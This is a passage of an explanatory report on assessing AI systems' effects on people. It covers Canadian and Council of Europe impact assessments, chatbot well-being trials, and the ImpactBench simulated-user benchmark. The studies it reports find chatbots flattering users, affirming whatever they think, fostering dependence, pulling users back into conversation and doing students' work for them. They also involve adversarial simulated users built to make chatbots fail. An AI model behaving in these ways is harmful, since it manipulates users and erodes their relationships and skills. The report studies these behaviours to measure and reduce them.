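Expert review is the main check on such answers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to confirm the impact level first, and to continue only after the department has resolved any discrepancies. It suggests allowing one to three months for a review. But level I systems do not need a review, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to reach level I also avoids the review that might have caught the error. For example, the Government of Canada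 placed a pilot that automatically scores job candidates at level I, with 28 points. Candidates could ask for an alternative procedure and appeal the result, which makes the low level easier to defend. Still, level I means "little to no impact", which is a strange way to describe a score that can keep someone from getting a job, and an outside reviewer might have questioned it.

### HUDERIA and the severity of harm

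The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts: an analysis of the system and its context, consultation, a detailed assessment of the harms, and a plan for dealing with them. An organisation can stop after the first part if it finds no significant risk or decides not to build the system. The method does not require a total score.

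The assessor describes each possible harm with four variables. Scale is how serious the harm is for a person who suffers it. Scope is how many people it affects and for how long. Reversibility is how fully those people can be returned to their earlier situation, and how much effort that takes. These three make up the harm's severity. The fourth variable, probability, is how likely the harm is to happen.

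Suppose a city wants software to process housing benefit for 20,000 people. Its assessors expect that all 20,000 will sometimes wait a day longer for a payment. They also fear that the software will wrongly stop payments to 40 people, some of whom could lose their homes. The delay is small in scale, wide in scope and easy to reverse. The wrongly stopped payments are grave, narrow in scope and hard to reverse, because people who lose their homes may not get them back when the payments resume.

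If the city rated the delay 1 for seriousness and a wrongful refusal 100, and multiplied each rating by the number of people affected, the delay would score 20,000 and the refusals 4,000, so the city would spend its effort on the delay. HUDERIA allows formulas but does not require one, and the Council of Europe advises that any formula should account for both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. If the city's officials look at the four variables side by side, they can see that the 40 refusals should come first.

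Scope also includes exposure, the proportion of a group that suffers the harm. Suppose 30 of the 40 wrongful refusals fall on the 300 claimants who speak little of the local language. One in ten of them would lose a payment, compared with about one in 2,000 of the other claimants. The citywide figure of 40 in 20,000 would not show this difference. The Council of Europe also suggests asking whether other systems with similar functions will add to the harm, a question that most of the instruments in the previous section leave out.

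Early on, the assessor answers what HUDERIA calls "zero questions" about whether the system should exist at all. These include whether existing methods could solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, whether the benefits and burdens would be shared fairly, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to manage the risks. If the city has a backlog because it has left ten posts unfilled, hiring people may be the better solution.

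The options for dealing with the remaining harms are, in order of preference, to avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The city could avoid wrongful refusals by software by letting it approve claims but never reject them. It could mitigate them by having an official phone each claimant before payments stop. Restoring would mean paying the arrears and helping a tenant get a home back, and compensation is for losses that nobody can undo. This order is useful because compensation is often the easiest option to promise before launch, when no one has yet claimed any.

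HUDERIA's weakness is the freedom it gives the organisation. The project team or the responsible authority chooses the method, decides how to combine the variables and can skip parts. Another city with the same facts could rank the delay above the refusals and still say it had followed HUDERIA. The Canadian questionnaire would at least give both cities the same level for the same answers.

It would probably be better to combine them. An assessor would describe each harm separately, as in HUDERIA, and a fixed rule would then set duties based on the worst harm instead of a total score. For example, any realistic chance of a grave and irreversible harm could require a human decision and an outside review, even if the rest of the system was harmless. People would still argue about what counts as grave, but a department could no longer offset the risk of an eviction with a good answer about its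 database.

### Consulting the people affected

Assessors can estimate scope from records, but they often have to ask people about scale and reversibility. For example, an official may regard a two-week gap in payments as brief, while a tenant knows that it would lead her landlord to start eviction proceedings.

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute designed an early impact assessment procedure for a planned collection of medical images in England's health service. Developers who wanted the images would first write down the harms their project might cause. They would then discuss the project at a workshop with patients and other members of the public, and revise their assessment. A committee would read the revised assessment before deciding whether to give them the images, so developers would have a practical reason to listen at the workshop.

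HUDERIA has a more general procedure with five steps. The team first identifies the people the system may affect, especially those who face more of the risk, would suffer more from it, or have little power over the design. It then considers its own blind spots, a step the Council of Europe calls "positionality reflection". A team of well-paid graduates, for instance, might not know how a benefits claimant without a computer would appeal a decision. In the third and fourth steps, the team decides what it wants to learn and chooses a suitable method. An online survey would be a poor choice for that claimant. Finally, the team holds and documents the consultation. When this edition appeared in April 2026, the Council of Europe still planned to publish detailed questions and examples of methods, so for now teams have to work out many of the practical details themselves.

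AlgorithmWatch CH (2025), a Swiss group that campaigns on automated decisions, goes further. It wants people who are subject to such decisions to take part in developing, using and evaluating the systems, and to be able to call on outside experts. The experts matter because a supplier can answer most of a lay panel's objections with technical claims the panel cannot check. The group also wants employees to have a say when their employer makes automated decisions about them.

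A common objection is that consultation is tokenism, in which the organisation picks the participants, tells them what it likes and carries on. There is a good deal of truth in this. Under HUDERIA, the whole consultation is optional. In Canada's questionnaire, consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody, earn 62 of the remaining 67 points and still get the full 15% deduction. An organisation can also consult the wrong people. When Public Services and Procurement Canada explains how it identified the needs that its pay assistant would meet, it describes talking to the staff who process pay cases, who said that looking up information took too much of their time. That was useful for designing the tool, but the answer does not mention asking the employees whose pay was wrong.

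The objection holds for consultations that cannot change anything, and those are fairly easy to recognise. Participants are wasting their time if the organisation has already signed the contract, or if it asks only how to explain the system and never whether to use it. A consultation is more likely to influence the decision if the organisation can still reject the system, and if participants receive the test results and independent help interpreting them. Paying participants also helps, since otherwise mostly people with free time will come.

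The organisation should also answer each concern in writing. Canada's peer review guide describes a similar process for experts, in which the department states the changes it will make or its reasons for rejecting a recommendation, and a senior official considers the response before launch. A claimant who points out that the appeal form does not work on a phone should get no less. A written answer does not force the department to fix the form, but it creates a record that a journalist, court or auditor can use later.

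A consultation is worth holding even if the people consulted have no power over the decision, because they can provide information that the assessor would otherwise lack. In the UK guide, for example, applicants warned about the wording of job adverts. But such a consultation does not justify telling the public that the people affected agreed to the system, because they may have objected and been overruled. To claim their agreement, an organisation has to give them, or a body that represents them, the power to refuse.

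## How can an AI system's effect on people's well-being be measured?

A woman who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might go to bed more cheerful, feel no more satisfied with her life, see less of her friends and be £15 a month poorer. Together these make up the chatbot's effect on her well-being, in the broad sense of how well her life goes. Some are good and some are bad, and no single questionnaire would measure them all.

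Psychologists use the term affect for what a person feels at a given moment or over a short period, such as cheerfulness. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. Functioning, which researchers often call eudaimonia after the Greek word for flourishing, covers things like purpose, close relationships and control over one's own choices. Objective conditions, such as a bank balance, are those someone else could check without asking how the person feels. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, groups affect, life evaluation and eudaimonia under the heading of subjective well-being. By 2023, 20 of the 27 national well-being programmes in its member countries included at least one subjective measure.

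### Two questionnaires and what they miss

The WHO-5 index, from the World Health Organization, consists of five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". People rate each from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Researchers add up the answers and multiply the total by 4, which gives a score from 0 to 100. The index mostly measures mood and energy.

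On Cantril's ladder, a common measure described in IEEE's *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)*, people say which rung they stand on, from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). Their answers reflect years of marriage, work and illness, so a month with a new app is unlikely to change them much, and an assessor with only a month would learn more from the WHO-5.

Both are validated, meaning researchers have checked whether the answers are consistent and agree with other evidence, such as a doctor's diagnosis. But a scale that works for one purpose can fail at another. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four of them agreed that they were dependent on AI, yet as a group they did not score as dependent on existing scales, which come largely from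 clinical work on addiction and attachment. The participants mainly meant that they used chatbots constantly, handed over tasks and were losing confidence in their own abilities. Some may have been using the word "dependent" loosely, but a developer that relied on the clinical scales alone would have missed what was bothering them.

### IEEE 7010 and its dashboard

Organisations can use the IEEE 7010 standard to choose and track such measures. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the standard, describe its well-being impact assessment in *IEEE 7010*. The assessment has five activities, and the paper uses the self-driving car as one illustration. Suppose a company wants to run self-driving taxis in a city.

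The assessment starts by identifying what the self-driving taxis are for, who will use them, who else they will affect, and what good or harm they are likely to do. The assessors then interview those people, including passengers, cyclists and human taxi drivers.

The second activity is to build a dashboard of indicators, which are measurable quantities that represent parts of well-being. The standard sorts indicators into twelve domains: affect, community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. For each indicator, the company records the source, the domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes it made. It often has to make changes because many established indicators describe whole countries. Before launch, the company's dashboard might look like this (the indicators and figures are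 invented).

| Domain | Indicator | Baseline | Forecast after a year | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | Average ladder score of residents without a car | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6 months |
| Health | Serious road injuries a year | 240 | 220 | 12 months |
| Work | Taxi drivers' median weekly earnings | £610 | £540 | 3 months |
| Community | Share of over-75s who see a friend every week | 58% | 62% | 12 months |

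In the third activity, the company plans and collects its data. It takes a baseline from users, other affected people, and a statistically similar population, and measures again once the taxis are running. Comparing the results with those of the similar population can change the conclusion. For example, if the ladder score of residents without a car rises from 6.4 to 6.5, but the score in a similar city without the taxis rises from 6.3 to 6.5 over the same year, the comparison suggests that the taxis lowered the score by 0.1. This estimate assumes that the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which nobody can verify.

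The company then analyses the results and uses them to improve the taxis. In the fifth activity, it repeats the process with better indicators. For example, if it finds that older people use the taxis mostly for hospital appointments, it may add a measure of missed appointments.

Before launch, the company can complete only the first two activities and part of the third. The dashboard above contains a baseline, a plan and a forecast, but the forecast is a guess that the method doesn't test. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to attribute changes in well-being to a particular product, and argue that organisations should respond by refining the assessment rather than abandoning it. That is good advice for a company whose taxis are already on the road, but it doesn't help one deciding whether to launch them. A pilot of twenty taxis in one district could test some rows of the forecast,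 such as whether older residents get out more, but it would hardly affect drivers' earnings across the city.

It is also unclear how much anyone uses the standard. Schiff and colleagues had no case studies to report when it was new. The standard, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2020), is still active and free to download, but the working group behind it has no current projects. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* plans workshops and proposals for further standards that build on this one. Public accounts of a company taking a real product through all five activities are hard to find. Some companies may have used the standard without publishing their results, but six years is long enough for a popular method to have produced a few published cases.

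### Trials with chatbot users

Researchers who study chatbots have mostly assigned people at random to different chatbots or activities, waited a few weeks and compared the groups' well-being scores. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from what they were assigned.

The best-known trial began as a safety project at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The company had never studied its users' emotional attachment before, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with one of three types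 of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot from 1 to 5.

By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because every group used it, and the holidays or the season could have caused both. Comparisons between the groups are more informative. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with either voice than with text.

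That adjustment is a problem for anyone deciding whether to add a voice. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who typed, and longer use was associated with worse scores. If the voice caused the extra use, any harm from that use is part of the voice's effect, so an assessor should not adjust for usage time.

Other trials have compared using a chatbot with doing another activity. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They measured loneliness with the 20-item UCLA scale, on which people rate statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone" from 0 to 3. They found no overall effect on loneliness or social health.

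*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) used a tougher comparison for a chatbot, texting another person. For two weeks, each of 296 first-semester students texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a short journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the university's account of the trial, the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal, and only the students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts their improvement at around nine per cent. Sam therefore looks harmless compared with journalling, but students who use it instead of texting a stranger appear to miss a chance to become less lonely. Which comparison matters depends on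 what lonely students would do without the chatbot, and many would not be texting strangers.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied the chatbot's personality instead. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model to produce five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional topics and others politics.

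In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warm version also felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, both by about 6 points. These effects were strongest for a moderately warm version and weaker for the warmest.

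None of this improved their well-being. Kirk and colleagues combined the WHO-5 with a questionnaire on depression and anxiety into a single measure of emotional health. They reported differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. (In the ChatGPT trial, one standard deviation of loneliness was 0.77 points on the four-point scale.) The difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any average benefit or harm from warmth over four weeks was probably small. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

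Twenty-three per cent of participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern that the averages hide and that Kirk and colleagues treat as an early signal of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who also discuss emotional topics. The pattern is a statistical profile, not a diagnosis, but it is relevant to developers choosing a chatbot's default personality.

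A chatbot can also affect how people feel about one another. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever they thought, while others had a neutral chatbot, a challenging one, or none. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They spent just as much time with other people, but the gap between how well they felt people understood them and how well they felt the chatbot did had shrunk.

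A product designed for well-being may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several institutions in which an app called Flourish seemed to help emotional well-being mainly by increasing positive feelings. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, even those who barely used it. People who keep using a well-being app are often the ones it suits, so counting only them would make the app look more effective than it is.

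### How many people a trial needs

The differences in these trials are small, and small differences require many participants. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. With less rounding, the top of the formula comes to 15.7. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a researcher divides 15.7 by 0.01 and gets about 1,570 people per group.

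| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 12,560 |

An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation can matter across a population, even though it is too small to matter for one person. Suppose well-being scores follow a bell curve and 5% of people fall below the level at which a doctor would worry. If everyone's score drops by 0.1 standard deviations, about 6.1% will be below that level, which is 11 more people in every thousand.

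By this formula, a trial with 183 people in two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Guingrich and Graziano's finding of no overall effect is therefore compatible with a harm as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found, or with a benefit of similar size. It is much weaker evidence of safety than the narrow interval in the British trial, though both could be reported as "no effect".

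Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring everyone at the start and adjusting for those initial scores. People who are lonely in week one are mostly still lonely in week four, so much of the variation in final scores has nothing to do with the chatbot. If the correlation between first and last scores is 0.8, the required number falls by 64%, from 1,570 per group to about 565. This adjustment probably explains much of the precision in the British trial.

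Large developers could afford trials of this size. Guingrich and Graziano paid each participant $110 for three weeks. At that rate, 3,140 people would cost about $345,000, plus staff and software. Time is a bigger obstacle, since a four-week trial would delay a finished model's release by at least a month. The results also go out of date quickly. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and by October 2025, seven months after they published, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.

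### Harm to a very small share of users

Average scores are a poor guide to rare harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this amounted to 1.2 million people, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users.

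If 0.15% of people are affected, a trial with 1,000 participants will include 1.5 affected people on average, and there is about a 22% chance (0.9985^1,000) that it will include none. A developer would need about 2,000 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one, and one case would not show what effect the chatbot had. To show that a new version doubles the rate, from 0.15% to 0.3%, the developer would need about 15,700 people in each group.

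Measuring average well-being would help even less. Suppose a chatbot lowers the well-being of that 0.15% by two standard deviations, which is disastrous for them, and has no effect on anyone else. The average falls by 0.003 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 1.7 million people per group to detect the change.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI detects attachment from what people write, not from a well-being questionnaire, and warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change its estimates significantly. For example, if 150 of 100,000 users are heavily attached, a hypothetical automated detector might find 90% of them (135) and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else (about 1,000). The resulting estimate would be 1.1%, more than seven times the true share, and nearly nine in ten of the people flagged would not be heavily attached. OpenAI's figure also covers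 a single week, so the share affected at some point in a year could be much higher.

A developer can partly avoid the need for a very large trial by recruiting people who are more at risk. If 5% of very lonely heavy users become strongly attached, a trial with 1,000 of them would include about 50 cases. But such a trial exposes vulnerable people to the suspected harm, so it needs close monitoring and a rule for stopping early. The developer could instead stage the release, giving a new version to a random fraction of users who have agreed to take part and surveying them alongside users who still have the old one. This could include enough people, but some would be using the new version before anyone knew its effects.

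### Heavy use and loneliness

The most widely repeated finding about chatbots and well-being is a correlation between heavy use and worse outcomes. In Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on dependence. This doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonelier people may have chosen to talk more.

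Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start does not solve this. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He becomes lonelier and starts chatting for half an hour a night, so the data will show heavy use and rising loneliness even if the chatbot did him no harm or comforted him. A trial could separate the explanations by randomly limiting half of a group of heavy chatbot users to ten minutes a day.

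Surveys of ordinary users have the same problem and others. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion paper to the ChatGPT trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. They also collected 4,076 survey responses through an optional pop-up on ChatGPT's website. Someone embarrassed about how much they rely on a chatbot may well have closed it. The conversation data don't depend on who volunteers, but they show only what people typed or said, not how their lives were going.

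Longer studies exist, but they are not randomised. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study by Folk and Dunn, who surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. They linked even small increases in chatbot use to greater loneliness. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters and invented companions, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still intensely engaged had lower well-being. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link.

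This fits the worry that chatbots crowd out friends. But the argument depends on current engagement, time with people and current well-being, which Zhang and colleagues all measured in the same follow-up survey. The data therefore cannot show which came first, and a person might turn to Character.AI after losing touch with friends. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not answer the follow-up survey. The results would overstate the harm if people whom the chatbot had helped make new friends lost interest in both the app and the survey, and understate it if the most troubled users dropped out.

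The surveys suggest that heavy, long-term use might cause loneliness, and the trials on companionship and loneliness cannot rule this out. Those trials lasted two to four weeks, mostly with short daily conversations, and friendships usually take longer than that to fade. A developer could reasonably treat such use as a suspected cause and test it, even though the evidence so far falls well short of proof.

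### People adapt

The same product can score differently depending on when it is tested. In the British trial, a preference test on the first day would have favoured the warm chatbot by a wide margin, and a test in the fourth week by a much smaller one. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on preferences from single conversations, which is when warmth is most appealing.

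People also adjust the standard by which they judge their lives. A man who has gradually stopped seeing his friends may still put himself on rung 6 of the ladder because an evening alone with a chatbot has come to seem normal. Asking how many people he spoke to last week would reveal the change. In the sycophancy trial, by contrast, people saw others as much as before but enjoyed it less, which counting hours would not have shown. An assessment of a companion chatbot therefore needs to ask people both what they do and how they feel about it, repeatedly over months.

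### Who decides what a good life is?

All of these measurements assume that someone has decided what to measure. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, and those who chose it were more likely to find it the easiest to talk to and the most understanding. They chose after short conversations, before they could have noticed any effect on their friendships. A developer could still argue, with some justification, that adults know what they want and that it is patronising to override their choice with a questionnaire. The participants' choice would count for more if they made it again after three weeks, knowing how earlier participants had fared.

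*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes judging AI by its effects on physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Any overall score depends on the weight given to each of these, and no experiment can determine the right weights. Suppose a companion chatbot raises emotional well-being by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers relational well-being by 0.2. With equal weights, it does more good than harm, but if relational well-being counts double, the weighted loss of 0.4 exceeds the gain of 0.3.

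Ruan and colleagues want the public to have a say in these choices, and they want safeguards so that a gain in one area cannot hide a serious loss in another. They have not yet tested the framework in a field trial, but developers can easily adopt the second proposal now. A developer can publish each result separately and commit before the trial to stopping the release if the loss in any one area exceeds a set limit. People likely to use the chatbot should help set that limit, and so should some of their friends and relatives, who have an interest in whether the chatbot replaces them.

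Even a well-chosen indicator will be wrong for some people. Someone who likes living alone and sees a friend once a month will get a low score for social contact without being any worse off. Researchers can address this by asking participants at the start how much company they want, then measuring how far their actual contact is from that amount. Guingrich and Graziano more simply asked participants whether their daily activity had helped or harmed their relationships with family and friends. This lets participants apply their own view of what a good relationship is, but it only works if they have noticed the change. Family or friends may notice a drop in contact before the participant does.

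## Can tests on simulated users show how a chatbot will affect people?

A trial on human users can need thousands of people and at least a month, so developers want something quicker before a release. Some have one AI model play a user and talk to the chatbot, and another model score the conversation. This can show fairly well how a chatbot behaves towards someone who is lonely, pushy or in crisis, but there is little evidence linking that behaviour to whether people end up better or worse off.

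### How a simulated-user test works

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several other institutions released ImpactBench, a broad public example of testing on simulated users, in October 2026. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course.

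The test starts from an expert's concern, for example that people who let chatbots choose for them will get worse at choosing. Researchers can't see that decline in a transcript, so they look for a behaviour they can see, in this case whether the chatbot invites the learner to weigh the two courses against her own interests. They call this a positive metric, because the chatbot passes if the behaviour appears. On a negative metric, such as using pet names for the user, it passes if the behaviour is absent. For ImpactBench, the model Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics from experts' submissions and older benchmarks (standard sets of tests), and the team then revised, merged or dropped them.

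Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. A scenario contains a persona, a reason for asking, and a hidden aim of making the chatbot fail. The learner, for example, tries to get the chatbot to pick a course for her. The scenario also sets objectives for particular turns, so at turn three she might mention that enrolment closes soon.

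Claude Sonnet 5 then plays the learner for up to six turns. Before each message, it plans how to respond to the chatbot's last reply, but the chatbot sees only the message itself. The messages are short and have occasional typos. The set objectives make the conversations more comparable. Two runs of the same conversation differed on whether they covered a planned objective 6.1% of the time with these prompts, compared with 18.9% without them.

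Finally, an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, reads the whole conversation. ImpactBench uses GPT-5.6 Luna as its judge. The judge gets the definition of the behaviour and a rule for mixed evidence, such as when a chatbot invites the learner to think in turn two but picks a course in turn five. It isn't told the hidden aim or whether the behaviour counts as good or bad. It answers yes or no to whether the chatbot showed the behaviour and gives a short reason. A clear comparison of the two courses would not be enough for a yes, because the chatbot has to ask the learner to do some of the weighing.

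A similar behaviour went wrong in one of the published conversations, in which a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure but dull job against an offer in another city. Terra began with questions and a framework for the decision. The user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, and Terra wrote, "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged this, Terra said it had been too certain and went back to the trade-offs. A test that scored only the last reply would have missed the failure. It is debatable whether it was a failure, though, since an adult who keeps asking for a straight answer may simply want one.

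### What ImpactBench found

ImpactBench has 809 metrics (460 positive and 349 negative) drawn from 26 benchmarks. Testing ten models on six scenarios per metric produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%.

| Model | Desirable behaviour shown (%) | Harm avoided (%) | Harm avoided, all benchmarks weighted equally (%) |
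|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1 | 68.4 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 59.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5 | 59.8 | 55.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5 | 49.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8 | 50.5 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4 | 38.7 | 32.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7 | 39.5 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2 | 29.8 | 25.8 |

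The models differ much more in how well they avoid harm than in how helpful they are. All ten did better on the positive metrics, but this doesn't show that avoiding harm is harder, because the two sets of metrics measure different behaviours and one set may contain harder cases.

The models did best on privacy and security and worst on learning, where they scored 45.9% on positive metrics and 16.3% on negative ones. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline, and it wrote a whole essay as well. The models also did badly on some behaviours that could make people attached to them. They avoided trying to draw the user back into conversation in only 1.7% of cases, and avoided excessive flattery in 36.7%.

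These figures don't estimate how often chatbots do such things in ordinary use, because the simulated user is trying to make the chatbot fail. The project's own experts rated the pressure on the chatbot as significant or extreme in 61 of the 86 conversations they checked.

The results for teenagers are mixed. Overall, the models avoided harm slightly more often with teenage personas than with adult ones, by 2.7 percentage points. But they were 26.7 points less likely to suggest small steps that the user could try alone, and 20 points less likely to give emotional support without fostering dependence (for example, by claiming personal affection). Each metric has only 30 teenage and 30 adult conversations, so these two gaps amount to eight conversations and six. With hundreds of metrics, some gaps of that size will turn up by chance. The gaps justify more tests of those behaviours, but they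 are only weak evidence that chatbots treat teenagers worse.

The ranking also depends on how the results are combined. A Stanford taxonomy of chatbot harms supplies 109 of the 349 negative metrics, so it accounts for nearly a third of the harm score. If each benchmark counts equally instead, GPT-5.6 Luna drops from second place to fourth. On another benchmark, about chatbots that intrude on a user's planning, all ten models failed every negative test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the scoring rules before blaming the models, which seems right.

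ImpactBench also publishes a "nutrition label" of grades for each model. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall but an F for promoting learning, so the overall grade is a poor guide for a parent choosing a homework helper.

### How far can the judge be trusted?

Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because two people who each toss a coin to decide will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

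κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here kappa is 0.667, which implies that chance agreement was 50%, since (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.667. The judge's agreement was two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is very common. If experts passed 90% of conversations, a judge that passed everything would agree with them 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

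Only 36 conversations, covering four metrics, had more than one outside reviewer. If "majority" is meant literally, the judge agreed on 30 of those 36, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 68% to 92%. If the figure covers all 162 reviewed conversations, the range is about 77% to 88%. Either way, the result doesn't establish how well the judge performs across all 809 metrics.

The experts also disagreed among themselves, so a judge trained to match one of them would often fail to match another. When they could choose between pass, borderline and fail, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict 73.3% of the time on whether a chatbot corrected a false sense of intimacy, but only 44.4% of the time on whether it helped someone learn step by step. Platformer reports that OpenAI's panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed in as many as 29% of cases about whether a response was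 desirable.

If the judge is wrong one time in six, whether or not the model avoided harm, its errors pull every score towards 50%. A model that really avoids harm 90% of the time would score about 77%, and one that does so 30% of the time would score about 37%. The gap would shrink from 60 points to 40, but the models' order wouldn't change.

Errors that favour particular models would be more serious. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, is also one of the ten models in the test. It came second on both measures in the main ranking, behind Terra, from the same OpenAI family, and a third model from that family wrote the scenarios. A language model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, though OpenAI's models may well be the best of the ten. The published margins of error don't account for how the scores might change with a different judge. Rescoring the same conversations with a judge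 from a company that has no model in the test would help to show whether the ranking is biased.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Developers run similar tests and publish some results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests and known risks. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests of emotional reliance and of responses to mental health problems such as delusions. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable responses in 27.3% of the mental health cases, and the October version in 92.6%. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

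Part of such a rise can come from the choice of test cases. OpenAI builds its tests around conversations that its existing models handle badly. Suppose two models each fail 5% of the time, but on different conversations. A test made up of the first model's failures will make the second look almost perfect. The improvement here is probably too big to come only from this effect, but its size is weak evidence of how much ordinary conversations improved.

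OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (6 August 2026) also includes conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers. The table shows the share of the chatbot's messages that followed OpenAI's safety policies, for the previous ChatGPT model and its two replacements.

| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant, June (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, August (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna, August (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1 | 98.1 | 97.7 |
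| Emotional reliance | 98.9 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Self-harm | 96.7 | 90.1 | 91.1 |

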